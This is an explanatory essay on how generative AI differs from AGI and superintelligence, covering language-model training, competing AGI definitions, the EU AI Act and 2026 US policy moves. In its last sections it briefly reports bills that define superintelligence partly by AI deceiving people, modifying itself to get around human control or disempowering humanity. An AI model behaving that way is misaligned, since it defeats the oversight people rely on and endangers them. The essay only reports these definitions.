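# General AI and generative AI: how they differ, and why worry about superintelligence is not worry about chatbots

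## What "generative" and "general" mean

Generative AI is software that produces new text, pictures, computer code or other material after training on many existing examples. ChatGPT is the best-known example. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most or all cognitive tasks. The two terms look alike and often appear in the same news story, but the ability to produce content does not make a system's intelligence general. Baum and Villasenor (2023) warned in *How close are we to AI that surpasses human intelligence?* that the terms have very different meanings.

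"Generative" describes a system's output and its training, while "general" describes the range of tasks it can do. Neither property implies the other, so a system can be generative, general, both, or neither.

Official definitions separate "generative" from "general." NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), a guide from the US standards agency, uses a 2023 executive order's definition of generative AI: models that "emulate the structure and characteristics of input data" to produce synthetic content. The definition sets no minimum or maximum number of tasks, so it covers a model that emulates only piano recordings as well as one that emulates most of the public web.

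Definitions of AGI rarely mention producing content. Bergmann and Downie (2024), in IBM's explainer *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?*, describe a hypothetical stage at which an AI system can match or exceed human cognitive abilities across any task. IEEE's overview, *Artificial general intelligence*, emphasizes transfer, the ability to apply what a system has learned to unfamiliar tasks without retraining. The definitions differ on how much a system must do to qualify, and some long predate today's products. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) lists a 1997 definition by Gubrud, which requires systems usable in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need human intelligence.

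Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best people at essentially all cognitive tasks. One definition in the same collection sets the gap at least as wide as the one between the most intelligent human and a mouse. Even careful writers conflate superintelligence with AGI. The summary at the head of Baum and Villasenor's article describes AGI as "a superintelligent AI recognizable from science fiction", although three of the four definitions in the article's table require only human-level performance.

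### Sorting data and producing data

Statisticians and computer scientists used the word "generative" long before anyone could chat with a language model, and they used it for a way of building classifiers. Take a spam filter. Let x be an email and y its label, "spam" or "ordinary". A discriminative classifier learns p(y|x), the probability of the label given the email. It needs to know what separates the two sorts of mail and nothing else about them. A generative model learns how the data themselves are distributed, either p(x), the probability of an email, or p(x|y), the probability of an email given its label. Bayes' rule then leads back to the label:

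p(y|x) = p(x|y) × p(y) / p(x)

Suppose that a quarter of all mail is spam, and that the word "prize" occurs in 40% of spam and 2% of ordinary mail. For an email containing the word, a generative classifier multiplies 0.40 by 0.25 for spam, which gives 0.10, and 0.02 by 0.75 for ordinary mail, which gives 0.015. The probability of spam is 0.10 divided by the total of 0.115, or about 0.87. A discriminative classifier estimates this probability directly, without estimating how often "prize" occurs in spam or ordinary mail, which is less work. Unlike the discriminative classifier, the generative one can also write new spam, though of very poor quality, by drawing words at the rates typical of spam.

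For sorting mail, the extra work looks wasteful, and for a long time most researchers thought it was. Ng and Jordan, in *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, quote the statistician Vladimir Vapnik's advice to solve the classification problem directly and never to solve "a more general problem as an intermediate step". They tested this advice by comparing naive Bayes, a generative method that treats the features of an input as independent once the label is known, with logistic regression, its discriminative counterpart. They proved that logistic regression makes no more errors than naive Bayes when data is unlimited, but naive Bayes can make fewer when data is scarce. Under certain conditions, the number of examples naive Bayes needs to get close to its own, higher error floor grows only with the logarithm of the number of features, while the number logistic regression needs may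 grow in proportion to the number of features. Their experiments on 15 datasets supported this pattern. *Discriminative classification with generative features* (2025) gives the rule of thumb that naive Bayes does better only when samples are small.

The boundary between generative and discriminative models is less firm than textbooks suggest. *Using the Naive Bayes as a discriminative classifier* (Azeraf, 2020) showed that naive Bayes, the standard example of a generative classifier, also fits the definition of a discriminative one, depending on how one computes with it. "Generative" therefore partly describes how a model is used, which helps in classifying language models.

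### Predicting text one token at a time

A large language model is a generative model of text. For any stretch of text, it gives a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. The *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026) give the example "The capital of Germany is", after which a good model should give "Berlin" the highest probability, "Bonn" a much smaller one and "Paris" a smaller one still.

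These single predictions add up to a model of whole texts. By the chain rule of probability, the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken given everything before it:

p(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a standard textbook, illustrates prediction with the words "So long and thanks for". The model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 as the next word, and then gives "the" a probability of 0.77 after "all". The probability that the text continues "all the" is therefore 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. The chain rule is exact, so a model with the right next-token probabilities in every context would have the right p(x) for every possible text. A next-word predictor counts as generative, even before it has written anything, because its predictions define a probability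 for every possible text.

To generate text with a language model, software picks a token at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text, gets new probabilities and repeats. Engineers used language models for speech recognition long before the large ones arrived, as *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) notes. In speech recognition, the probabilities help to choose between candidate transcripts. A phone keyboard that suggests the next word does the same kind of calculation as ChatGPT, with a smaller model and a person to accept or reject the suggestion. Popular guides tend to miss this continuity. The University of Calgary's *AI vs. GenAI* (2025), for example, lists predictive text with spam filters and chess programs as "traditional AI" that does not create anything, and classes ChatGPT as generative AI.

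Not every model that predicts words is used to write text. Models in the BERT family learn to fill in a hidden word from the words on both sides of it. Developers mostly turn them into classifiers, and Jurafsky and Martin do not count them as generative.

Training needs a measure of how bad a prediction was, called the loss. Lecture slides from Vassar College (2025) define it as the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that really came next. If the model gave that word a probability of 0.7, the loss is −ln 0.7, or about 0.36. At a probability of 0.1, the loss is 2.30. At 0.01, it is 4.61, as shown in the table of logarithms in *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 20* (Thomas, 2025). A probability of 1 gives a loss of zero.

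The average loss over the two words with probabilities 0.7 and 0.1 is 1.33. The training procedure, gradient descent, makes small changes to the model's internal numbers that lower this average. If these changes raise the second word's probability from 0.1 to 0.3, its loss falls to 1.20 and the average falls to 0.78. Adding up the losses is the same as multiplying the probabilities and taking the negative logarithm, so a lower loss means that the model assigns a higher probability to the training text as a whole. *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026) states the objective in this form, as finding the internal numbers that make the training texts as likely as possible. This is precisely what people mean when they say that a generative model learns to resemble its data.

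Training a model to predict the next token requires no human labels, because the text itself supplies the right answer at every position. Developers can therefore use far more text than people could annotate. *Large Language Models* (2025), a paper written for physicists, gives a typical range of 10¹¹ to 10¹⁴ tokens. This text covers many subjects, and knowing about them helps a model predict it. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this with sentences whose last word a model must guess. One lists roses, dahlias and peonies and ends in "flowers", another requires the square root of 4, and a third requires the author of *A Room of One's Own*. Learning some botany, arithmetic and literature therefore lowers the loss. How far such training can carry a system towards general ability is disputed, but the objective does not restrict the model to a particular task.

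A language model can also do the spam filter's job of classifying text. Jurafsky and Martin show how to classify the mood of a sentence by giving the model the words "The sentiment of the sentence 'I like Jackie Chan' is:" and checking whether "positive" or "negative" is the more probable next token. Contrary to Vapnik's advice, the developers solved the more general problem of modelling text, and the resulting model can also classify it.

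Image generators usually use a different method, called diffusion. In training, developers add random noise to pictures in steps until nothing recognisable remains, and a network learns to estimate the noise so that software can remove it. To make a new picture, the software starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, guided by a written description.

### From text predictor to chatbot to agent

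A model fresh from this training, called a base model, continues documents and has no particular tendency to answer questions. A plain request for a translation may not work, because on the web a request might just as well be followed by another request. The user has to make the task look like a web page instead. In slides from a lecture at UC Berkeley (2026), the user does this by listing English sentences, each followed by an equals sign and its Chinese translation, and leaving the last translation for the model to complete.

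Developers turn the base model into a chatbot through further training, called post-training. This usually begins with instruction tuning, in which the model trains on examples of instructions paired with good responses. *The Post-Training Frontier* (Sharma, 2026) describes this data as small and curated, in contrast to the mass of internet text used before. The loss can still be the negative logarithm of the probability of the next token, but the model now comes to resemble examples that somebody chose to show how an assistant ought to behave. Calling it a model of human writing in general is therefore already slightly inaccurate.

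The next stage of training uses human ratings. People see two answers to the same request and mark the better one. Developers use thousands of these choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a score. In the usual formula, the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are the two scores, so an answer that leads by one point has about a 73% chance of being preferred. The language model then generates answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. This process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, a set of slides for the RLHF Book, credits it with the direct, conversational style that made ChatGPT easy to use every day. The model still generates text as before, but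 it is now trained to produce answers people approve of instead of to match the next word in a corpus.

Some tasks don't need ratings because software can check the answers. A mathematics problem may have a known answer, and a program can be run against tests. The model makes many attempts, an automatic check marks each one, and training strengthens whatever led to the attempts that passed. Models trained this way write out their working at length before they answer. A University of Washington (2026) lecture presents this as new behaviour that post-training makes possible, not just an improvement to existing behaviour.

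Reinforcement learning moves a model away from being "generative" in the original sense. Suppose web pages answer a certain puzzle wrongly six times out of ten. A perfect generative model of those pages would also get it wrong six times out of ten, because any other rate would raise its loss. Reinforcement learning against the correct answer pushes the error rate towards zero, which makes the model better at the puzzle but worse as a model of the web. Describing it as a machine for reproducing its training data is therefore accurate only before this later training.

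A chatbot's provider normally puts a hidden instruction, called the system prompt, before the user's text to set the assistant's role and tone. The model's own settings don't change during a conversation, so the only information about the user it can use is in the text it receives.

That limit explains what tools and memory add. A tool is a function that the model can call, such as a web search or a program that runs code. The model writes a request in an agreed format, naming the tool and filling in the details. Ordinary software then runs the tool and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. For memory, the software saves notes outside the conversation and feeds them back later. An agent is a model connected to tools and left to carry out a task over many steps. It starts with a goal and repeats this process in a loop, with a check at each turn for whether the task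 is complete.

"AI agent" has no agreed definition either. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, trace the confusion back to the 1970s and find that leading companies still define the term differently. OpenAI emphasizes the delegated task, describing "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic emphasizes that the language model itself directs the process and the use of tools. Lassiter and Bent treat the matter as one of degree, rating systems on how they interact with an environment, learn and adapt, work without guidance, pursue goals and stay consistent over time. EU law does not define "agent", and the European Commission says only that an agent will typically contain a general-purpose model and some kind of interface.

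Tests for agents show how little the word "generative" now covers. In one benchmark that Lassiter and Bent describe, a response is correct if the model uses no tool when the task calls for none, or chooses the right tools with the right details when the task calls for them. The benchmark doesn't score whether the output looks like human writing. An agent that books a train still produces tokens at every step, and in that sense it is as generative as its base model. But its user and developers judge it by what it does, including whether it bought the ticket and whether it bought anything else.

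### Four kinds of system

These two definitions give a grid for classifying any system. The rows show whether its developers trained it to produce data resembling the training data, and the columns show how wide a range of tasks it can do.

| | Narrow | Broad |
|---|---|---|
| **Not trained to generate data** | A chess engine | A hypothetical agent that learns a wide range of tasks by trial and error alone |
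| **Trained to generate data** | An image generator | A frontier language model |

A chess engine outputs moves, but it is not generative, because it compares positions to find a winning move and is not meant to produce games that resemble a collection of old ones. It is also useless for writing an essay on the causes of the First World War, an example Baum and Villasenor suggest. An image generator can draw a cat or a cathedral but cannot do the user's accounts. A frontier language model, meaning one of the most capable at a given date, can write a poem, translate a contract and correct a program.

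No existing system of comparable breadth fits in the top right cell. The cell belongs on the grid because the definition of AGI does not require generative training. A system could in principle become widely competent by acting in many environments and learning from success and failure, without ever fitting a model to text or pictures. Some researchers also look for generality in explicit structure, such as symbolic reasoning, and IEEE counts this among the main lines of work on AGI. If one of these approaches succeeded, it would produce general AI that is not generative AI in any useful sense.

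A system marked "broad" in the table is not necessarily AGI, because breadth comes in degrees and is separate from how well a system performs. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) discusses a scale that rates the two separately. The scale rates AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at the board game Go, as narrow but at the level of the top one per cent of skilled people. It rates early chatbots such as Bard as general but at the lowest level, comparable to an unskilled person. Those ratings are old, and language models have improved a great deal since, but the scale is still useful because it allows a narrow system to be far stronger than a broad one at its own task.

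Some generative AI systems are narrow, but not because they are generative. Popular explainers often claim that generative AI is task-specific by definition. The technology site MakeUseOf, for example, says it produces content "within a niche" and "can only do what it was programmed to do, no more, no less", whereas AGI has no such limits. That description fits Jukebox, which makes music, and StyleGAN, which makes images, but not GPT-4, which the site also lists as generative and which by then was answering questions on law, medicine and programming.

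Coursera's *Artificial General Intelligence vs. AI* makes a subtler version of the error when it presents ChatGPT as "generative AI, not artificial general intelligence", as if a system could not be both. A given version of ChatGPT may fall short of AGI, but we have to establish that by testing what it can do, because it does not follow from how the system was built.

European legislators assumed nearly the opposite. *Recital 99* of the AI Act calls large generative models "a typical example" of a general-purpose AI model, which the Act defines as one that displays significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The recital's reason is that these models produce content flexibly, and it mentions images and video as well as text, so a large image generator might count as general-purpose in law although the grid above lists it as narrow. That depends on what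 counts as a distinct task. Under Recital 98, which the European Commission quotes in its guidance, a model should count as significantly general if it has at least a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) and was trained with self-supervision on a large amount of data. Size is a rough proxy for generality, since on that wording alone a big enough model trained only on music would qualify.

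Generative AI is only a "typical example" of general-purpose AI under the Act, but some readers treat the two as the same. *Navigating Generative AI Under the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), a guide from the law firm WilmerHale, says the Act refers to generative AI as general-purpose AI, which treats the grid's two dimensions as one. "General-purpose" is also a much lower standard than AGI, since a model can handle a wide range of tasks and still do many of them worse than a competent person. LawAI's *Concepts in advanced AI governance*, a review of 101 definitions of 69 terms, notes that writers often use "generative AI", "foundation model" and "frontier AI" interchangeably. This does little harm while all three terms describe the same few products. It would do more harm if someone built a powerful system that wasn't generative, because rules written for "generative"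 AI might not cover it.

The abbreviation "GAI" adds to the confusion because it can mean either generative AI or general AI, so readers have to rely on context. NIST's risk guide uses it for generative AI, as does edX's *What is artificial general intelligence?*, in a passage meant to explain how generative AI differs from AGI. The glossary site SEOFAI uses it for human-like general AI in its entry for *General Artificial Intelligence*. "GenAI", the form in NIST's *generative artificial intelligence* glossary entry, avoids the problem.

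## Definitions of AGI and superintelligence

Researchers agree that AGI has to be broad, but disagree about how broad and about what it should be good at. Some definitions are based on what a system can already do and others on how well it learns, while OpenAI's definition is based on how much paid work it could take over. A system can therefore count as AGI under one definition but not another, even when nobody disputes what it can do.

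### Definitions of AGI

Mark Gubrud used the term "artificial general intelligence" in 1997, in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper about how new technologies might upset the balance of military power. He defined it as AI that rivals or surpasses the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and is useful in almost any industrial or military operation, such as running a mine, piloting an aeroplane or planning a battle. Such systems did not have to be conscious or work like a brain, as long as they could replace people.

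Gubrud's paper had little influence on AI researchers, who later came up with the term independently. Around 2002, Ben Goertzel was looking for a title for a collection he was editing on AI with broad abilities. Shane Legg, a former colleague who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence", and the book appeared under that name in 2007. In its opening chapter, Goertzel and his co-editor Cassio Pennachin define AGI as having a reasonable degree of self-understanding and self-control, and the ability to learn to solve unfamiliar problems. They wanted to distinguish this work from "narrow AI", the single-task programs that dominated the field. Their definition emphasizes learning more than Gubrud's does.

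Also in 2007, Legg and Marcus Hutter, his doctoral supervisor, published a mathematical definition in *Universal Intelligence*. In words, intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". In symbols:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every μ in E

Here π is the agent, or more exactly the rule it uses to choose each action based on everything it has seen and done so far. μ is an environment, which returns an observation and a reward after each action. E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and in which the total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ. K(μ) measures the environment's complexity as the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. The sum, Υ (upsilon), is the agent's intelligence.

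The factor 2^(−K(μ)) gives simple environments more weight, so a high score in one complex environment cannot make up for low scores in many simple ones. Suppose one environment takes 5 bits to describe and another takes 10. Their weights are 1/32 and 1/1,024. An agent that scores 0.9 in the simple environment and 0.2 in the complex one gets a weighted total of 0.9/32 + 0.2/1,024, or about 0.0283. An agent with the opposite results gets about 0.0071.

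Nobody can compute this score exactly, because no program can find K(μ) for every environment. The value of K also depends on the choice of programming language. Leike and Hutter showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that an unlucky choice can give even a theoretically ideal agent a low score, and concluded that the measure is entirely subjective. The formula ranks agents, but it does not set a threshold for AGI or show where people would rank.

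François Chollet, then at Google, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill is the wrong thing to measure. With enough training data or enough hand-written rules, developers can make a program very good at one game without making it any quicker to pick up another. Chollet defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". A simplified version of his formula is:

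intelligence ≈ average over tasks of (skill reached × difficulty of generalizing) / (prior knowledge + experience)

Chollet's measure divides the skill a system reaches by the sum of its built-in knowledge and the examples it needed. Two systems might reach the same level at an unfamiliar puzzle, each starting with built-in knowledge worth ten examples. If one needed ten further examples and the other needed 10,000, their skill would be divided by 20 and 10,010, so the quick learner would score about 500 times higher. Chollet designed a set of puzzles around this idea, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a rule has changed them, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Chollet limits the comparison to the kinds of task that people face, whereas Legg and Hutter count every environment a computer could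 simulate.

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It does not specify whether this includes plumbing and nursing, or whether "most" refers to jobs, hours or wages. The standard also shifts with the economy. In 1800 most people worked on farms, so autonomous machines that could plough, sow and harvest better than people would have gone a long way towards meeting it. Once machines do a job cheaply, employers pay less for it, and more of the economic value lies in work that machines still do badly.

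The AGI label can also have commercial consequences. *The Information* reported in December 2024 that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed to treat AGI as achieved once OpenAI had systems that could generate at least $100 billion in profit. Profit depends on prices and competitors as well as on a system's abilities, so a company could in principle reach that figure with a very popular narrow product.

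*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, rates AI systems by how skilled they are and whether they are narrow or general. It rates AlphaGo as narrow but highly skilled, and early chatbots as general but weak. The scale has six levels, starting with Level 0, which is no AI. An "Emerging" system is about as good as an unskilled person or somewhat better. "Competent" means at least as good as the median skilled adult, "Expert" means the 90th percentile, "Virtuoso" the 99th, and "Superhuman" better than everyone. General systems are rated on a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills, and a system's level is the one it reaches on most of them. Morris and colleagues suggest that "Competent AGI" comes closest to what many earlier writers meant by AGI. They do not fix the list of tasks, so two examiners could rate the same system differently.

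*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks and colleagues, October 2025) sets out a fixed list of abilities for judging whether a system is AGI. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #64*, Hendrycks and colleagues complain that AGI has become a "constantly moving goalpost" because the criteria change whenever specialized systems master something that once seemed to need human intellect. They define AGI as a system whose "cognitive versatility and proficiency" at least equal those of a well-educated adult. They adapted their list from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by giving people many different tests and looking for groups of tests on which the same people did well. The list has ten domains worth ten points each, and a system needs all 100 points to count as AGI.

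| Domain | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The first version of the paper gave GPT-5 a total score of 58. GPT-5's abilities are very uneven: it got full marks in mathematics, matching an educated adult, and zero for storing new memories.

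This unevenness is also a reason to be careful with the method. People who do well in one of the ten abilities usually do fairly well in the others. The theory describes how abilities vary among people, and GPT-5's profile is very unlike a person's. Weighting the abilities equally is also a choice. Doubling the weight on storing memories, and shrinking the other nine to make room, would lower GPT-5's score from 57% to about 51%. The score is still more informative than a yes or no, because anyone who disagrees with the weights can look up the score for each ability.

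### Definitions of superintelligence

Definitions of superintelligence differ much less than definitions of AGI. In 1965, the British statistician I. J. Good wrote about an "ultraintelligent machine" that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* made the word familiar, defines it as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute organized in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing systems that could "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks".

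The definitions also differ on whom the system must outperform and by how much. The Statement compares it with every living person. Bostrom's book mentions only "humans", although an article he wrote in 1998 specified "the best human brains". None of these texts puts a number on "greatly" or "significantly". For Morris and colleagues, a system in the general column reaches the highest level, artificial superintelligence, if it outperforms everyone by any margin.

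Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. At 10,000 times human speed, it would take about three seconds to read a book that takes a person eight hours. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing organization at very general problems. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a person and much better at thinking, roughly as much better as people are than other animals. His definition therefore depends on results, and a large enough group of human-level systems might meet it.

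A system that is far better than people at only one thing is not superintelligent. Pocket calculators have been better than people at arithmetic for half a century. Bostrom gives the example of Deep Fritz, which plays chess better than any human but is intelligent only at chess. In their table, Morris and colleagues rate AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as "Superhuman" but classify it as narrow AI.

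A simple average of scores across domains can rank a narrow system above a more general one. Suppose a person scores 10 in each of ten domains, while a chess engine scores 1,000 in chess and zero in the other nine. The engine's average is 100, ten times the person's. Definitions of general ability avoid this in different ways. Legg and Hutter cap the reward from each environment at 1, Hendrycks and colleagues cap each domain's score at ten points, and Bostrom and the Statement require superiority to humans at almost everything. Breadth matters to the argument that superintelligence is dangerous because a chess engine cannot use its skill at chess to write malware or win over an ally.

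### The mathematician with no yesterday

A system could outperform professional mathematicians and do other mental work about as well as an educated adult, yet retain nothing from the previous day's work. It would start each day with everything it learned in training but no record of the proof it was halfway through. Language models already have this limitation between conversations, unless other software saves notes for them.

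| Definition | Verdict | Deciding point |
|---|---|---|
| Gubrud | Not AGI | It could fly one mission but could not run a factory for a month |
| Legg and Hutter | A score, with no pass mark | It loses reward wherever an early clue matters days later |
| Chollet | A score, with no pass mark | Its theorems count for little, and its speed at picking up a new task counts for a lot |
| OpenAI's charter | Depends on how employers divide up work | It can do jobs that end with the day but not those that build on last week |
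| Morris and colleagues | Arguably "Competent AGI" | It matches skilled adults on most tasks, if learning within a day counts as learning |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Not AGI, with a score of at most 90% | It gets no points for storing memories |
| Bostrom | Not superintelligence | It greatly exceeds people in one field only |
| 2025 Statement | Not superintelligence | It does not outperform everyone on essentially all tasks |

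This system would not count as superintelligent, because it is outstanding only at mathematics. Whether it counts as AGI depends on the definition. Morris and colleagues rate a system by what it does on most tasks, so one serious gap need not disqualify it. Hendrycks and colleagues require competence in all ten domains, so scoring zero in one rules it out. Its mathematical skill can't make up for that, because an educated adult's level would already earn full marks in mathematics. On Chollet's measure, its mathematical record may even be a misleading sign of its intelligence, if developers achieved it by training the system on a huge number of worked proofs.

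Under OpenAI's charter, an AI system could come to count as AGI because firms reorganized their work, even if the system itself stayed the same. A firm using a system that keeps no memory from one day to the next might break its projects into pieces that each take less than a day, with a written handover every evening. If enough firms did this, the system might outperform people at most economically valuable work and so meet the charter's definition.

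Handovers also make it harder to say whether the system is the model or the product built around it. A model that cannot remember anything may be part of a product that keeps notes for it. Under Gubrud's definition, this would matter little if the product ran the factory well. Hendrycks and colleagues warn against giving full credit for such substitutes, which they call "capability contortions". Long notes can hide a missing memory in short tasks but fail when there is too much to read or when the useful lesson was never written down. The AI mathematician may therefore pass or fail depending on whether the examiner tests the model or the product.

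Human cases can be ambiguous too. Henry Molaison, an American, lost the ability to form most new long-term memories after a brain operation in 1953. He still scored above average on intelligence tests, and few people would say that he lacked general intelligence, but he could not live independently or hold an ordinary job. People will be inclined to call the forgetful mathematician AGI if they think of general intelligence as the power to reason, but not if they think of it as the power to replace workers.

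Two people might agree on every test result and still disagree about whether a system is AGI, because one of them requires lasting memory and the other does not. More testing cannot settle that disagreement, though it can settle narrower questions, such as whether the system learns from last week's mistakes or could run a project for a month. When a company executive says that a new model might qualify as AGI, as OpenAI's president Greg Brockman did of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the claim means little until he says which definition he is using.

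### "General-purpose" AI in European law

The EU's AI Act uses a similar term, "general-purpose AI model", for a broader category than AGI. These models have to be competent at many tasks, but they need not match human performance, act autonomously or learn after training. The models behind ordinary chatbots therefore qualify, and their providers have to document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

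Under guidelines that the European Commission issued in July 2025, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. A model that meets these criteria does not count if its abilities are too narrow.

The Act has stricter rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning those whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is one of them. Even these stricter rules compare models with other models, so a model could fall under them while performing worse than people at most jobs. No provision takes effect when a system becomes as capable as a person.

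### "Super Intelligence" in US government documents

The US government has moved the word "superintelligence" much further from its usual meaning. On 22 September 2026 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that he would use the word for AI, because "artificial" makes it "sound fake" (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). A week later he signed Executive Order 14434 (White House, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*, 2026). The order directs federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in letters, websites, reports and other non-statutory documents, as far as the law allows (full text in Hindustan Times, *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*).

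Section 3 of the order gives "Super Intelligence" the same meaning that an existing statute gives "artificial intelligence." Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* summarizes that meaning as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. The new name therefore covers simple systems as well as very capable ones, including a federal agency's spam filter, which predicts whether an email is unwanted.

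On the day Trump ordered agencies to replace the term "AI" with "super intelligence," he also launched America.gov, a website where people can ask a chatbot about government services in plain language. It runs on Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok, and the White House used the new term to describe it, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. The chatbot is nowhere near superintelligent in Bostrom's sense.

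The order's reasons fit its definition poorly. Its opening section praises "today's frontier systems" for opening up new forms of creativity in science, medicine and almost every other field. That could justify a special name for the most advanced models, though not the name for something that outperforms everyone at nearly everything. But Section 3 also applies the name to simple classifiers.

Outside the government, little changes for now. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) notes that the order changes no statute, places no duties on private companies and has no penalties. On 8 October, Trump posted that the White House considers anyone who keeps using the old term to be "THE ENEMY", but he named no punishment.

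The order also set a task that could have more lasting effects, giving the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days, until 28 November 2026, to propose a legal definition of Super Intelligence and assess whether it should expand or replace the statutory definition of AI. No definition appears to have become public by the end of that month. Kratsios may still have met the deadline because, as Arnold & Porter point out, the order does not specify whether the proposal will be published.

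On the day of the deadline, Trump was still objecting to the term "artificial intelligence". He criticized a Fox News journalist for using it and wrote that Paul Atkins, chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), "will soon be making that term mandatory". The quotation comes from the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *Trump Says Term 'Super Intelligence' Will Be Mandatory for Use in US* (2026). The executive order gives the SEC no specific role in defining the term. Unless the president or Congress replaces it, the definition in section 3 stays in force, and "SI" has the same meaning as "AI" in the statute.

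A new definition would have to reflect the capabilities that the order's opening section describes. Because that section is about existing systems, the definition would probably cover today's frontier models. It might exclude the spam filter, but it would be unlikely to limit the term "Super Intelligence" to systems that do not exist yet.

### The Sanders–Casar bill

On 23 September, the day after Trump's UN speech, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar presented a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. They use the word for something dangerous and more capable than people, which is closer to Bostrom's meaning. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that a system meets the bill's definition if it either beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of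 humanity.

The cognitive test changed while the sponsors were preparing the bill. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary from early September, applied it to systems that "match or exceed" people across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. In the later release, carried in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, the test was whether a system "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains". The earlier wording describes AGI at least as well as superintelligence. It would probably have banned the forgetful mathematician, which matches educated adults across a broad range of work. The later wording would not, because the mathematician exceeds people in only one domain.

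Even the later wording sets a lower bar than Bostrom's, because it omits "greatly" and says "most domains" rather than "virtually all". It also doesn't specify whose performance counts. If "human cognitive performance" means that of an average adult, the ban could cover a system that specialists still beat in their own fields, but it covers far fewer systems if the phrase means the best performance of any human. In a post quoted in Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), Sanders described the target more narrowly, as "an artificial mind smarter than any human, capable of operating independently beyond our control". That is close to the 2025 Statement, with loss of control added.

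A system meets the danger test if it could cause a catastrophe, even if it is not better than people at most things. It could be poor at poetry, law and accounting and still fall under the ban if it could plan and carry out an attack on humanity. Such an attack would probably take many skills, so the two tests may often cover the same systems. But Bostrom's definition leaves open whether a superintelligence is harmful.

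The bill also covers less capable systems. It would ban those with what the sponsors call "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which according to Roll Call include deceiving people, modifying their own functions and helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It would also pause work on "advanced AI" until a new federal department had written safety rules. Stan gives the threshold for advanced AI as 10²⁵ training operations, the figure the EU also uses for systemic risk. The research group Epoch AI has estimated that GPT-4, released in 2023, took about twice that. The pause would therefore affect work on the kind of model behind today's chatbots, while the permanent ban is meant to prevent anyone from building superintelligence or its precursors.

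An earlier Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, would require the government to test advanced systems and assess the prospect of superintelligence. Legisletter's *S. 2938* summarizes the bill's definition of superintelligence as AI that can work autonomously for long periods in open-ended settings, match or exceed people across most domains, and potentially modify itself to get around human control. This sets a lower standard for cognitive performance than the final Sanders–Casar wording, because matching people is enough. But it also requires long periods of autonomy, which would exclude the mathematician that forgets everything overnight.

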